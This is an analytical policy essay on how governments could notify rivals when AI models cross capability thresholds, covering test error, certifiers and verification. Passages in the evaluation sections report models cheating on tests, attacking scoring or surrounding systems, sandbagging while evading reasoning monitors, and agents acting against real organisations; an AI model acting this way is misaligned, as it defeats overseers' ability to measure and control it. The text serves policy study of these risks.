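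Earlier classifications were even more tentative. In June 2025, OpenAI announced extra biological safeguards because its models were approaching the High level. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Treating a model as High means applying the safeguards without first proving they are necessary. An agreement therefore has to specify whether a precautionary classification counts as a finding, or companies and governments will decide for themselves.

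### Sources of error

Cheating by the model can greatly change a test result. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability (AISI uses 80%): 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, meaning that it got a passing result without doing the task as intended. Counting these attempts as successes rather than failures raises the time horizon. METR did not consider the estimates robust.

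The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR measures ordinary software work rather than attacks, but suppose an agreement set its threshold at 20-hour tasks. The model would be well below it by the lowest estimate and far above it by the other two.

A model that cheats on a cyber test by breaking into the scoring system has still shown that it can break into something, so it isn't obvious that cheating should count as failure. OpenAI built a test to see whether models given very hard hacking tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. Benchmarks also score shortcuts differently. ExploitBench gives full credit for any successful break-in, even through the wrong flaw, whereas ExploitGym,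 another of OpenAI's tests, gives credit only if the model used the intended flaw.

Tests of written knowledge have a different weakness, because answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. Virologists averaged 22% on the virology troubleshooting test, while Astra scored 56%. But a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work, reported in 2026, found no significant difference on its main outcome between those who had help from mid-2025 AI models and those who did not.

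That result is a good reason to doubt that high test scores alone show a model would make novices dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the models were useless. If the researchers split the participants evenly and half of those without AI had succeeded, about 72% of those with AI would have had to succeed for a trial of this size to detect the difference four times out of five. The trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The models were also more than a year older than Astra.

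Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a result may not reflect what they would do in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught by the systems monitoring its reasoning. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so the finding is better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it tends to do. Anthropic says in its August risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a developer suspects a model of holding back, OpenAI's framework calls for finding a better method of elicitation or assuming a cautiously high result. The second option is sensible when deciding on safeguards, but it would also produce more mistaken notices.

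Developers can underestimate a model even when it does not deceive them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### What ten attempts can show

Even an honest, well-designed test gives an uncertain result when testers run it only a few times. In UK AISI's simulated network attack, one version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible values for the true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the test indefinitely.

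Statisticians call this range a *95% confidence interval*. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the true success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The last two rows of the table show the ranges for the same proportions with 50 attempts.

| Result | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
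|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 45% to 74% |

The first two intervals overlap for most of their length. If the agreement set the threshold at success in more than half of attempts, neither result would show whether the model had crossed it, because the first version's true success rate could be above one half and the second's could be below. With 50 attempts each, the intervals just separate, though even 30 successes in 50 would not firmly establish a rate above one half.

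Evaluators can easily repeat an automated test 50 times, but the most persuasive evidence is much harder to reproduce. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours of work by a model running up to 64 copies of itself, and OpenAI then reported the flaws to the software's makers. Once the makers fix them, nobody can repeat the same attack on the current version. An agreement should therefore require many attempts at the automated tests and accept that expert-led tests will provide only a handful of results.

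### How often would an alarm be right?

A positive test result is less convincing when real crossings are rare. Suppose that one in ten of the models tested has crossed the threshold, and that the test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the models that have not crossed. These figures are invented, but a test with those error rates would be fairly good.

Among 1,000 models, 100 have crossed, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 have not, and the test flags 90 of those. So 170 models get a positive result, and the chance that any one of them has really crossed is:

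80 / (80 + 90) = 47%

A government that sent a notice after every positive result would be wrong slightly more often than right. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of models that have crossed the threshold. A positive result would be right 89% of the time if half of the models had crossed it, but only 14% of the time if one in fifty had. Using a compute threshold to select the largest models for testing should make a positive result more likely to be right, because a larger share of the tested models will be dangerous.

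"Cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold" is a weaker standard than a positive test. A careful developer would say this about nearly every model that has crossed and many that have not. Suppose it says this about 95% of the models that have crossed and 30% of the rest, then applies the original test to all of those models. The table compares three rules for sending notices.

| A notice goes out when | Notices per 1,000 models | Correct notices | Share correct | Crossings missed, out of 100 |
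|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 170 | 80 | 47% | 20 |
| The developer cannot rule out a crossing | 365 | 95 | 26% | 5 |
| The developer cannot rule it out, and a further test is positive | 103 | 76 | 74% | 24 |

Notifying B whenever a crossing cannot be ruled out misses very few crossings, but about three in four notices are false alarms. If notice waits for confirmation, about three in four notices are correct, but nearly a quarter of real crossings are missed and notice of the rest arrives later. Neither rule is clearly better, because the first gives B more time but less reliable information.

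The third row also assumes that the further test makes its mistakes independently of the first. If both stages use the same scaffolding, or count cheating the same way, they will tend to be wrong about the same models. A good further test would use a different method, as OpenAI did when it followed benchmarks with attacks on real software. It should also rarely flag harmless models. If it wrongly flagged only 2% of them instead of 10%, about 93% of confirmed notices would be correct.

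### A provisional notice, then a confirmed one

Requiring both notices would give B an early warning without asking it to treat a suspicion as a fact. In country A, the procedure could work like this:

1. When the company formally concludes that it cannot rule out a crossing, it tells A's government, which sends B a provisional notice within 72 hours.
2. The company completes further tests within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days.
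3. A's government then confirms the notice, withdraws it, or extends the period and explains why.

For Astra, B would have received a provisional notice by 9 August and a confirmed one by 4 September. OpenAI announced its second conclusion 26 days after reaching the first. A 30-day limit would therefore have been enough, but one case is a poor guide to how long other developers would need.

Provisional and confirmed notices must look different and mean different things. With the invented figures above, B's officials should read a provisional notice as roughly one chance in four that the model has crossed the threshold, and a confirmed one as three in four. About 7% of the models with withdrawn notices would still have crossed it, not much less than the 10% assumed before any testing, so a withdrawal should report what the tests found instead of declaring the model harmless.

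Experts have shown some support for this approach in principle. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 166 specialists conducted in autumn 2024. Respondents generally wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty, and most wanted companies to disclose publicly that a model had exceeded one and to inform key stakeholders. They also agreed that current limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply. The survey covered what companies should report, so its results do not imply support for telling a rival government.

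The fixed deadline is essential, because otherwise a government could leave every notice provisional. A deadline would suit cyber capabilities better than biological ones. A company can confirm a cyber capability in weeks by having the model break into real software in a laboratory. It cannot test whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon by letting them make one, and a trial with harmless materials may be inconclusive, as the one with 153 participants was. Provisional notices about biology could therefore remain open for a year or more. The agreement could allow this if A repeated its tests every few months and told B whenever the results changed.

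## Who would certify the crossing, and would a rival believe it?

Nobody in 2026 could certify a crossing in a way that both the United States and China would accept. Developers have full access to their models, but a rival government has little reason to believe them, and the bodies it might believe have no access. The most workable arrangement is probably for the notifying country's AI security institute to certify crossings, using tests that the rival's experts have agreed to and can partly repeat.

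| Certifier | Access it needs | Likely bias | Secrets it would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None beyond what it has | Towards the result that suits its business | None |
| A's AI security institute | The model without its safeguards, before release | Towards its own government's policy | What the model can do, and some of the company's methods |
| A private auditor | Models, records and staff | Towards the company that pays it or lets it in | Much of what an employee knows, possibly at several competing companies |
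| B's own testers | At least a supervised way to question the model | Towards suspicion | The model's answers, which could help B to copy it |
| An international body | A right of entry in both countries | Towards the members that fund and staff it | The secrets of both countries |

### The developer

So far, the developer alone decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI determined that Astra was Critical, and no outside body had to agree. A notice based on the company's finding would be the quickest to send and would reveal the fewest secrets.

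But B's officials would have to allow for two opposite biases. A company may understate an ability that would require expensive safeguards, or overstate one to impress customers and investors. It can do either without publishing a false number, by choosing which tests to report.

The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much that choice can matter. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and judged it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On difficult science questions, CAISI scored DeepSeek's model at 90% and Opus 4.6 at 91%. But on CAISI's own hacking benchmark, DeepSeek's model scored 32%, an estimate from part of the test, and Opus 4.6 scored 46%.

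CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to check that it was running the model correctly. This check is useful for any certifier because if two laboratories get the same score on one test, a later disagreement on another is less likely to come from a mistake in the set-up.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is good practice, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. CAISI's figures show Chinese models falling further behind American ones, while an independent index shows a roughly steady gap. CAISI and a Chinese company had each published the result that favoured its own country.

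### A's own AI security institute

A government institute has no product to sell and can get access that outsiders can't. UK AISI and CAISI, for instance, have tested leading American models with the safeguards switched off. Since an agreement would make A's government responsible for the notice, A's own institute is the obvious body to check the company's finding.

The American institute is poorly equipped to certify a crossing. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and an allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had stopped publishing its research, and the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's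 staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that the centre might soften its findings to please the industry.

Beijing would probably read a certificate from such a centre as a statement by the White House, so the certificate would add little evidence to the notice it comes with. The connection also has an advantage, because the White House can order a second test or promise an update, which a technical agency with no access to the president cannot do.

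Beijing would also struggle to find out how the Americans had tested the model. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the administration had not released it. There may be good security reasons to keep the tasks secret, but Beijing can't judge a pass or a fail without knowing roughly what the test involved.

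A friendly third country might be able to certify the crossing instead. Britain looks like a good candidate because it has a well-funded institute and no major AI developer to protect. The institute, UK AISI, tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October the British AI minister said it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

A month earlier, though, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts both episodes. The administration then dropped its request, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*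 (2026). So Washington could cut off even a close ally's testers, and those testers could therefore promise Beijing little as certifiers.

Testing a dangerous model can itself cause harm. UK AISI has disclosed that during a routine cyber evaluation its AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. An institute that certifies dangerous models would need to contain them at least as well as their developers do. If a British test of an American model damaged a Chinese network, the certifier would be responsible for the kind of incident that the US–China channel exists to report.

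### A private auditor

American policy currently relies on private auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company chooses its own auditor, who must check whether the company's controls work but doesn't have to rule on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

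California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it does not itself require them to hire any.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By late November the two companies had admitted, or agreed to admit, these teams:

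| Company | Evaluator | What is public about the work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture | Access comparable to an employee's, with Anthropic paying |
| Anthropic | METR | Employee-level access for a team of six |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
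| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the firms' assignments from OpenAI, and none is to certify what a model can do. But their access would suit a certifier well. OpenAI promises its assessors saved copies of models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers, as each evaluation requires. That might let an auditor see an ability emerging during training, months before anyone tests the finished model.

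B would want to know who pays these auditors and who edits their reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty's parent company already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules.

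The sharpest dispute has been over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish. It kept a right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions.

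Apollo's terms at OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how outside evaluation works in practice. A team of six will spend four months at the company and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may say that OpenAI refused to. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

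These terms are a decent compromise for a domestic audience, because a reader in Washington who sees that a passage is missing can ask Congress to find out why. A reader in Beijing can only guess, and the missing passage might be the evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

Small teams will also miss things. One security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* compared METR's six people with the large resident teams that examine banks, and thought the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Employees also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how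 they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

### The rival's own testers

B would most readily believe its own experts. Government experts already test rivals' open-weight models, at least in one direction, since American and British institutes regularly test Chinese ones. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and later DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The test of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, is the more interesting case because it began before the weights were public. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI reported their joint results on 23 July, a week after the release. CAISI (2026) gives these figures:

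| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% and GLM-5.2's zero. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it access.

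Two foreign governments learned a good deal about a Chinese model in a week without holding its weights, which is encouraging for verification. But Moonshot was selling access to the model, and its hosting setup limited the institutes to a few tests. They based the model's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than those of other models. A company with a model at the Critical level would probably not sell unrestricted access to it, especially to a foreign government.

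There appears to be no public record of Chinese and Western government bodies testing a model together. The Kimi K3 test was joint, but only between the British and the Americans.

American officials would have a specific reason to refuse Chinese testers, who could use the test results to help copy the model. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Distillation needs only a model's answers, and a serious test collects a great many of them. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, a network-attack test, can use a billion tokens. The model writes only some of these, but the transcripts would still include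 worked examples of an attack by the most capable attacker available, which would be excellent material for training another model to do the same.

B would be giving away information too. To find out whether A's model could break into the kind of system that runs B's power grid, B's testers would have to build a realistic copy and have the model attack it. If A kept the records, it would learn how the grid's defences worked and perhaps where they failed.

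### An international body

A body that belonged to both sides, or to neither, could in theory avoid these problems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would grow in stages, from joint model evaluations by national institutes to shared safeguards, compliance monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to set up.

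Belfield's agency would grow out of an international network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026. China was not among the members that Belfield listed. It leads the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, 29 countries have signed that organization's founding agreement, but the United States, Japan and the European countries have stayed out. The United States and China therefore each belong to a body that the other would not accept as a judge.

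The main incentive Belfield proposes for joining is access to advanced chips, which states outside the system would lose. The current talks can't offer that. The same Chinese column reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip export controls off September's agenda.

The European Commission may be the closest existing equivalent to an outside certifier with legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself. It can do so when a company's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientists. It can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers cover American and Chinese developers that put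 their models on the European market.

The European Commission's evaluations are much less useful for a model that a company keeps to itself. The Commission would also need Washington's or Beijing's consent to act as certifier between them, and both might object to giving it their companies' secrets. Its results could still be used to check a notice about a model already on sale.

### Checking a result without receiving the weights

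Much of the literature on verifying AI agreements looks for ways to let B check A's result without trusting A or receiving its model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties: making sure that the right model takes the test, protecting both sides' secrets during it, and having a test that works. Cryptography and secure chips can help with the first two. In outline, the procedure would go like this:

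1. A runs the file of weights through a standard formula that produces a short *hash*, a kind of fingerprint. Changing a single weight would change the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. A gives B the hash.
2. The two sides agree on the test software and load it, with the model, into a *trusted execution environment*. This is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the machine's owner.
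3. The chip produces a signed statement that the model with that hash got a certain score. B receives the score and the signature, and neither the weights nor the answers.

B's secret tests could go into the protected environment too, so that A never read them. Nvidia already sells AI chips with a version of this technology. But A would own the building and could spend months attacking the chip in private, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. If A broke the protection, it could forge a score. B might also extract the weights by hiding a flaw in the test software.

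| Method | What B could check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That two tests used the same file | Available |
| Questions to a hosted model | How the model does on B's own tests | In use, but only where the company sells access |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether employees tell the same story as their government | Established in other fields |
| Trusted execution environment | That an agreed test gave the reported score | Basic versions exist, but may not resist a state |
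| Repeating work in a data centre that both sides trust | That A's records are genuine | Proposed |
| Tamper-proof processors attached to AI chips | What the chips have been running | Proposed |
| An AI evaluator that both sides trust | Complicated claims, without exposing the evidence | Proposed, and dependent on progress in AI |

Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart survey need years of development, but the two point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. B could send three experts to A's laboratory to watch the test run on A's machines. A could let them choose some of the tasks and search them on the way out. The experts would take home a score and their own impression of whether anyone had cheated.

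A notice is easier to prove than most claims in arms control because A is asserting that its model *can* do something, and one good demonstration would be strong evidence of that. B could choose a hardened system and watch the model break in. B would still have to rule out help from A's best human hackers, since OpenAI's threshold requires an attack without human intervention, but observers in the room could manage that.

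No demonstration can prove that a model *lacks* an ability. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage warns that a laboratory might deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them, and suggests rewarding whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose this. A hash doesn't help if B never learns that the more dangerous file exists. So B can check a notice much more easily than it can confirm that no notice was due.

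### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union spent years arguing over whether nuclear tests had crossed an agreed threshold. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974, banned underground tests with a yield above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tonnes of TNT). Each side measured the other's tests with seismometers thousands of kilometres away.

The relationship between a test's seismic magnitude, m, and its yield in kilotons, Y, is roughly:

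m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

The value of b is about 0.8, but a depends on the rock. The old, hard rock around the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits seismic waves well, while the hotter rock deep beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs them. A Soviet test therefore registered about 0.4 magnitude units higher than an American test of the same size. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would have overestimated a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and mistaken a legal 150-kiloton test for one of more than 470 kilotons. Correcting for only half the difference would still have given an estimate of about 270 kilotons.

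American analysts knew about the difference but disagreed about its size. The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that several Soviet tests had probably violated the limit, though the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union denied it. That year, the seismologists Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes used a different kind of seismic wave to calculate that the seven largest Soviet tests since 1976 had all been close to 150 kilotons. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the estimates were what one would expect if the Soviet Union had observed the limit.

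The treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests once it was in force. This information would have shown each side how to interpret the other's signals. But the United States hadn't ratified the treaty, in part because officials said they could not verify compliance, so the two sides never exchanged the data that would have helped them do so.

The two governments resolved this by measuring explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The Americans favoured placing a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculating the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of this kind for planned tests above 50 kilotons.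 The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed and about seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test.

Brundage sees the experiment as an inspiration for AI. He thinks rival militaries might eventually test each other's systems, but he recommends pilots with companies' models first. The experiment is a good precedent for agreeing on how to measure before making accusations. The two governments also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could raise them. An AI agreement could use similar language about honest mistakes near a threshold.

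AI differs from nuclear testing in several ways, most of which make a crossing harder to verify. An explosion has one true yield, even if nobody measures it well, whereas a model's ability depends on the tools and computation that its testers give it. Seismometers around the world can detect a large explosion, but a model on a company's computers produces no such signal. The scientists at Semipalatinsk could measure a bomb without learning how to build it, but a tester who has spent a week with a model may have much of what is needed to imitate it. The last difference favors AI. A country that admitted exceeding 150 kilotons was admitting a treaty violation, whereas under a duty to notify, A breaks the agreement only by keeping quiet.

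American and Chinese institutes could compare their AI tests more easily than Washington and Moscow compared their nuclear instruments, which required setting off two bombs. The institutes could download the same open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, run their own cyber tests on it, and exchange scores. Each would learn how strict the other's tests were without revealing anything about an unreleased model.

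### Who decides what is serious?

Even with identical scores, the two governments would have to agree on what the scores meant. In the Huxiu column, a commentator raises a Chinese version of this concern, though his view is not an official position. According to American reports, the US–China channel would be for AI incidents that could seriously threaten national security. The commentator asks whether each government would judge for itself if an incident was serious enough, or whether they would decide together. The published text doesn't specify this. He argues that China insists on reciprocity because a definition written by one side would make the telephone line a means of pressure that could be used at will. He adds that there is no list of incidents that both sides recognise, and no third party that could inspect their records.

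A capability threshold would make this dispute harder. Suppose Washington proposed OpenAI's definition of Critical as the threshold and ExploitBench as the test. Beijing could object that an American company had written the definition, an American university had built the test, and an American institute would grade it. Washington would object too, because as long as American models are ahead, the United States would cross any shared threshold first and send most of the early notices, even if the wording were reciprocal.

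Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful about the alert system. He told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require the two countries to trust each other strategically first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. He would have them agree on a protocol for classifying incidents, among other things. A capability agreement could similarly include an annex that lists the tests and the scores that lead to a notice, and that neither side could change alone.

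No list of tests will cover every crossing, so each government should also be free to send a notice about its own model whenever it considers the danger serious. Neither government should be able to declare that the other's model has crossed the threshold. If country B suspects that a model in country A has crossed it, B could have a right to ask whether A has run the listed tests and to receive an answer by a fixed date.

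### A false alarm and a false denial

A certifier can report a crossing that didn't happen or miss one that did, and the two mistakes damage trust differently. After a false alarm from A, B may rush to patch its systems for nothing, and after several, B's officials will stop hurrying. But A has at least shown that it sends bad news, and it can explain what went wrong with the test.

A false alarm can be dangerous if soldiers act on it before anyone has checked it. The Huxiu column recounts a CNN report that American military analysts used an AI chatbot which wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the chatbot's claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. A mistaken notice about an AI weapon could lead to a similarly hasty response.

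In a false denial, A says or implies that no model has crossed, and B later finds out that one had. B can't easily tell whether A missed the crossing or hid it. Suppose B starts out 90% confident that A is honest. An honest A would still miss some crossings, about 24% with the invented error rates used earlier for confirmed notices, while a dishonest A would report none. After one unreported crossing, B's confidence should fall to:

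(0.9 × 0.24) / (0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 1) = 68%

After a second, it should fall to about 34%. B would also have to reconsider every earlier period in which it had heard nothing, because a crossing might have gone unreported then too.

A false denial does much more damage than a false alarm if government B fears that its rival, A, is concealing what its models can do. But A might also exaggerate their abilities to frighten its neighbours, and if B suspects this, it would take a false alarm as evidence of bluff.

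A's institute could make an honest miss easier to prove. Every three months it could write up the required tests, keep the report secret and give B only its hash. If an unreported crossing came to light a year later, A could open the old reports, and B could check them against the hashes to confirm that nobody had rewritten them. The reports might show that a competent test failed to find the ability, or that A had known all along.

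## Would a duty to notify discourage testing?

A duty to notify could discourage testing if it covers only crossings that somebody already knows about. A company that never tests its model's hacking ability won't learn that the model has crossed a cyber threshold, so it will have nothing to report. Economists described this problem in product safety in the 1980s, and there is some evidence of it in the regulation of toxic chemicals and the reporting of epidemics. No public evidence shows an AI developer avoiding a test for this reason, but no government yet has a duty to tell another about a model's capabilities. The best protection is probably a duty to test, combined with mild consequences for giving notice.

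### Two parties who might prefer not to know

The company and the government in country A have different reasons to avoid finding that a model has crossed the threshold. The company's reasons are mostly commercial, since a crossing may mean expensive safeguards, a delayed release and lost customers abroad. In June 2026, for instance, a suspension cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. A company that expected something similar after every notice would have a reason to run fewer and less demanding tests. It might care only about what the two governments would do next, not about whether B's military knew about the model.

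A's government has a stronger reason to want the result, because the model might help its own spies or threaten its own power grid. But once it had the result, it would have to tell a rival what A's technology can do. It could avoid this without breaking the agreement by making sure nobody formally told it, for example by leaving domestic reporting voluntary or giving its AI security institute no power to issue findings. The American federal government is already close to this position, though not necessarily by design, because it relies on companies to volunteer their findings.

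A remedy aimed at the company may not affect the government, or the reverse. Fining companies that skip tests does little if the government doesn't want to know which ones did, and diplomatic pressure on A's government is also of little use if the company has kept that government ignorant.

### The economics of not looking

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) find, paradoxically, that a seller who can test a product before selling it will test it and disclose the results unless disclosure is mandatory.

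A duty to disclose can discourage testing because it changes what buyers infer from a seller's silence. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent seller may be hiding a bad test result. Buyers assume the worst, so the seller does better to test and publish. If the law requires sellers to publish whatever they find, a seller who obeys the law and stays silent cannot have tested. Buyers then no longer take silence as a sign of a bad result, so sellers can skip testing without raising suspicion.

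In that model, testing is free. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) adds a testing cost that differs between firms and assumes that buyers can't tell whether a firm that discloses nothing has tested. A firm then tests if the information is worth more to it than the test costs. Polinsky and Shavell prove that mandatory disclosure makes the information worth less to the firm, so fewer firms test.

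Suppose a product is equally likely to be harmless or to do each buyer 4 units of harm. When buyers expect harm *h*, the firm earns:

Profit = (10 − h)² / 4

This is a simple case of Polinsky and Shavell's profit formula, with invented numbers. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 if the product is harmless and 9 if it isn't, or 17 on average. A firm that doesn't test earns 16, because buyers expect 2 units of harm. The test is therefore worth 1 to the firm.

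Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result stays silent, and buyers cannot tell it from a firm that never tested. Suppose two firms in three test, and one of the two gets a good result and publishes it. The other stays silent, as does the untested firm. Buyers expect 3 units of harm from a silent firm, which earns 12.25. A firm that tests earns 25 with a good result and 12.25 with a bad one, or about 18.6 on average, so the test is worth about 6.4. Firms whose tests cost between 1 and 6.4 would test under voluntary disclosure but not under a legal duty to disclose.

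In this model, testing still has some value under mandatory disclosure, partly because good test results attract customers. A notification agreement would lack that reward, since B would hear nothing about a harmless AI model. The incentive not to test could therefore be stronger than it is for ordinary products.

Less testing isn't always a loss, because some tests only help a seller get a better price. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that people gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. But a test that reveals a serious cyber capability lets people patch their systems, so skipping it would be a loss.

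### A small model of the choice

A developer's decision can be put in similar terms. Suppose that testing a model is worth 10 to the company, for reasons such as safety and sales, and costs 2. There is a 30% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, in which case the notice costs the company 40. If the company tests and reports honestly, it can expect:

10 − 2 − (0.3 × 40) = −4

If it doesn't test, it gets 0, so it doesn't test. An expected penalty above 4 for not testing would reverse the choice. The fine would have to be larger than that, because the authorities won't catch everyone. If they caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed 16.

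The company would also test if B treated every untested model as having crossed the threshold. It would then lose 40 by not testing, and testing would give it a 70% chance of avoiding that loss. A milder response from B would also be enough, as long as the company's expected loss from not testing was above 4.

The next table keeps the other figures and changes only the chance that the model has crossed.

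| Chance of a crossing | Company's expected result from testing | Expected penalty needed to make it test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +6 | None |
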